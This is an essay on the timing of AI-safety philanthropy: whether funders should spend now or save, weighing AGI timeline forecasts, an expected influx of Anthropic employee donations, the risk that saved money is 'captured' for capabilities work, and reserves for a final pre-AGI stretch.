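Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give November 2030 as the median date for the first general AI system. They see a one-in-four chance that it arrives before late March 2028, and the same chance that it arrives after October 2036. Counting from December 2026, these dates imply an average arrival rate of about 18% a year until late 2030, and about 12% a year for the six years after that. In October 2022, when Cook and Corlouer were choosing their inputs, the site's median was 2040.

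Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it sooner. On November 10 they forecast that 2027 would probably bring AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is a yearly rate of roughly 40% to 90%. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even under their fastest forecast, the chance of so much acceleration from AI by November was less than 4%.

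Forecasts that change quickly are hard to plan around. In April 2026, after three months of new evidence, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

Recent experience is a reason to take the highest figures seriously. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, were among those who underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short record, and progress that has beaten forecasts can still slow down.

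Some safety work may still be worth paying for after the first general AI exists. If the chance of that is a half, the Metaculus forecast implies a p of about 9% until 2030. But if a project takes two years to produce results, the last useful date for funding it is two years before the AI arrives. That roughly halves the time left, so p doubles to about 18%. Both figures are above 7%, so on these forecasts an ordinary investor should spend now with or without capture.

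All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and Lifland and colleagues say the same of their own forecast. If the pause they favour happened and p fell to 3%, saving would make sense again, but the savings would be exposed to capture for much longer. A capture hazard above 2.7% would then be enough to make spending the better choice. Slowing AI would therefore make capture more important than it is today.

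### Giving before the flood

A year before Anthropic listed, Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that small donors should give before the company's staff could. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. If the donor gives it all this year instead of half each year, the extra $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget. It would have added only 1% to next year's. The charity can also use the later money better if it has had time to grow first. Kaufman already wished he had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

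The replies were sceptical. Dickens gave Anthropic a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and about an even chance of never doing so, but it went public within a year. Another commenter doubted that newly rich staff would follow through on giving, since few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall. That doubt is still reasonable. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks AI donors may well act with more urgency than earlier ones but finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

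Canelakes reports estimates that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in roughly $53 billion more from the company's match. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. This year Anthropic itself has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, with the first grants going to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter.

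The amount of new money depends heavily on how fast people give. The estimate of $37 billion a year assumes that donors give away 10% of their $370 billion annually. A contributor to Asterisk's discussion points out that wealthy Americans have historically given more like 1% to 1.5% a year, which would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion. If a tenth went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million to $600 million a year at the historical rate, or $3.7 billion at the 10% rate, which is twice its expected funding for 2026. Alexander Berger, who may advise many of these donors, told Smith that he has "basically no idea" what will happen.

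Kaufman's advice has held up well so far, though largely because of money from another source. The funders in the *Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025, so their giving has roughly tripled in a year. About half of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, whose wealth is mostly from Facebook. One reply to Kaufman explains that this makes hurrying less valuable for everyone else, because a large funder that expects a surge in donations can make its own grants earlier until a dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving cites the expected donations as a reason for its recent growth.

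Capture is one more reason to give early if it threatens the donor's own savings, but a reason to wait if it threatens future donors, because less money will arrive and a later dollar will be worth more than it otherwise would be. This reason to wait is too weak to matter much. Suppose, as in Kaufman's example, that a tenfold increase in funding makes each dollar worth a tenth as much, and that savings earn 7%. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile only for a donor at least 93% sure that the extra money won't come, so capture would have to take nearly all of it.

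### How fast can safety groups grow?

A funder who fears capture could spend everything at once, but much of that money would be wasted because research groups need time to find people, train them and decide what to work on. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that safety has more promising projects than people to carry them out.

Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. If $100 million were the entire budget of a small field, spending it evenly over five years would then produce about three times as much research as spending it in one year. With an 18% yearly chance that the time for useful work runs out, spreading the money is still about twice as good. Adding a 2% capture hazard, with h at 0.5, lowers that to about 1.9 times, so capture barely weakens the case for a steady pace.

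The assumption is too pessimistic for a single grant in a large field, where a funder with $100 million can support several groups at once. It also leaves out ways of raising the limit. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI-safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Another new programme seeks people to found safety projects, especially staff at frontier companies. If it works, it will add capacity to the field and move some talent out of capabilities work.

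Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to expand. This makes early grants attractive even to a funder that doesn't fear capture, as long as the money pays for growth. A binding promise to fund a group for five years can also give it the confidence to hire now, without it holding five years of cash. The money not yet paid out is still exposed to capture at the funder, but new trustees would find it harder to redirect money they legally owe to the group.

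Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start an institute. A typical grant there now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Moving this fast may be right when time is short, but a funder who reduces vetting to escape capture could end up supporting a group that itself turns to capabilities work.

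### What a funder learns by waiting

Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what it will look like or what would reduce it. He thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem or repeat what others would have done anyway. But early effort to attract more people to the field or improve its direction might be worth ten times as much as the same effort later.

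He was writing when surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The danger is much closer now, and people can test their ideas on capable models instead of imagined ones. A funder may still learn a great deal by waiting, but will have fewer years to use what they learn. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out another reason to start early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each piece of work done by then will matter more.

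Learning raises g in the saving rule. If three years of experience doubled the good that a safety dollar does, the annual rate g would be about 23 percentage points higher. Added to a 7% return, that would outweigh the combined 18% for p and 3% for capture. So a funder who expects to learn that fast has a good reason to wait, even on fairly short timelines.

Capture weakens this argument more than the others, because a holder needs freedom to act on new knowledge, and the same freedom allows a move into frontier development. Suppose a fund with broad powers gains 10% a year from learning, while one with a narrow purpose gains 4%. If h is 0.5, the broad powers are worth having only if they add less than four percentage points a year to the hazard. They might well add more than that for a wealthy person who spends every day with AI developers, but they probably wouldn't for a board with no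 ties to the industry.

A funder can learn some things without saving much. It can make several small grants this year, use the results to help judge which groups do useful work, and keep the rest of the money for those that do. This exposes less money to capture than saving the full amount.

### Money for the final stretch

Some funders want to keep a reserve for the last months before powerful AI, when they will know much more about what it looks like. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close. In the model, a funder who could spend 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm would do 36% better than one who got no warning. A funder who could spend 20% over a year would do 56% better.

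More surprisingly, the possibility of an alarm also made faster spending beforehand look better, probably because emergency money achieves more when it can build on earlier research. They assume that, because of panic and secrecy, doubling the emergency budget would produce only about 4% more research, while doubling the research already done would make the same budget 23% more productive.

AI workers could make money spent later far more useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that once AI can do a research job, a funder can hire as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, with no search or training. This would require a long enough period in which such systems exist and people can still control them, which is more likely if progress is slow.

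The reserve is more exposed to capture than any other money because it waits longest and becomes most valuable when the temptation may be greatest. A captured dollar might also do more harm then than now, since AI workers that can do safety research can probably also do capabilities research. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a usable final stretch in four years. Ignoring investment returns, a dollar saved for it would have to do twice as much good as a dollar spent today. If the capture hazard starts at 2% and grows by 30% a year, as in the earlier example, the reserve has a 14% chance of capture and the saved dollar would have to do 2.5 times as much good.

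A funder also has to be able to spend the reserve quickly. In a six-month emergency, shares that the owner can't sell for a year won't help, and a grant from a foundation that takes nine months to approve it will arrive too late.

### Should funders plan for short timelines?

Forethought argues that funders shouldn't concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives next year, even though later there would be more time and more people to help. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes by the end of 2027, experienced researchers can do a lot, but nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. Money has more uses if automation comes around 2035.

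Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if people kept control of AI. Its two estimates are that this future would be 30% to 50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, because a slower transition makes it less likely that a handful of people seize power. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore worth more if automation comes in 2035. These are rough guesses, and Forethought says its researchers could easily have ranked the short timeline first on a different day. They also left out how likely each date is, which a funder has to consider.

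Capture makes it riskier to save for 2035, since the money has to avoid capture for nine years. Suppose automation is equally likely in 2027 and 2035, and that success in the later case is worth 40% more. A dollar saved for 2035 earns 7% a year but arrives too late if automation comes in 2027. A dollar spent today helps in both cases, though its effects wear off at the rates Cook and Corlouer guessed. They also guessed that influence became about 7% harder to buy each year between 2015 and 2022, and the table assumes this continues.

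| What the dollar buys | Spent now | Saved for 2035, no capture | Saved for 2035, 2% capture hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| Influence | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

With h at 0.5, a hazard of only 2% a year eliminates the advantage of saving in both rows. The harm matters less here than the long wait, because about 16% of the money would be lost to capture by 2035 even if the captured money did no damage. Capture is therefore a serious objection to saving for medium timelines, but it hardly matters to a funder who expects AI in 2027 and should be spending anyway.

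Someone could accept Forethought's view and still spend early. Training researchers and building institutions now will help in 2035 if the people stay in the field. The leakage share then matters more than the hazard to savings, because those people will have nine years to leave for an AI company.

### Four funders

The weight of these considerations depends on who holds the money. A small donor with cash can't change how crowded the field becomes, but can give before Anthropic's staff are free to. Their decision therefore depends mainly on the expected fall in g, and removing the risk of capture wouldn't change it. The exception is a donor to work that people with AI shares are unlikely to support, such as campaigning for a pause. The expected influx of money gives that donor no reason to hurry, so their decision depends mainly on p instead.

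Lab employees face the choice later, when they can sell their shares. By then their colleagues can sell too, and much of the fall in g may already be over. Suppose an employee expects r + g to be 20% and p to be 18%. The two nearly cancel, so a 3% loss from capture tips the balance towards giving. The employee's own hazard may well be higher than the 2% assumed in that figure, because their work, friends and wealth are so closely linked.

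Unlike a small donor, a large independent foundation can give more than the field can absorb. It should give as fast as good organisations can grow, and capture mostly affects where it keeps the rest of its money. A company-linked fund may never have promised to fund safety work. The *Bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about a quarter of its planned spending. For such a fund, the chance that its directors choose other purposes outweighs everything else. This drift counts once in the rule, as collapse does.

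| Funder | Term that dominates | Would the decision change without capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Small donor with cash | g, because richer donors are coming | No; give soon either way |
| Lab employee with shares | λ(1 + h), once high returns and short timelines roughly cancel | Often; without capture, waiting may be slightly better |
| Large independent foundation | g, because its own grants use up the best opportunities | Rarely; the growth of its grantees sets the pace |
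| Company-linked fund | The chance of drift plus λ(1 + h), because the company's leaders control the money | Only if the fund has first committed the money to safety |
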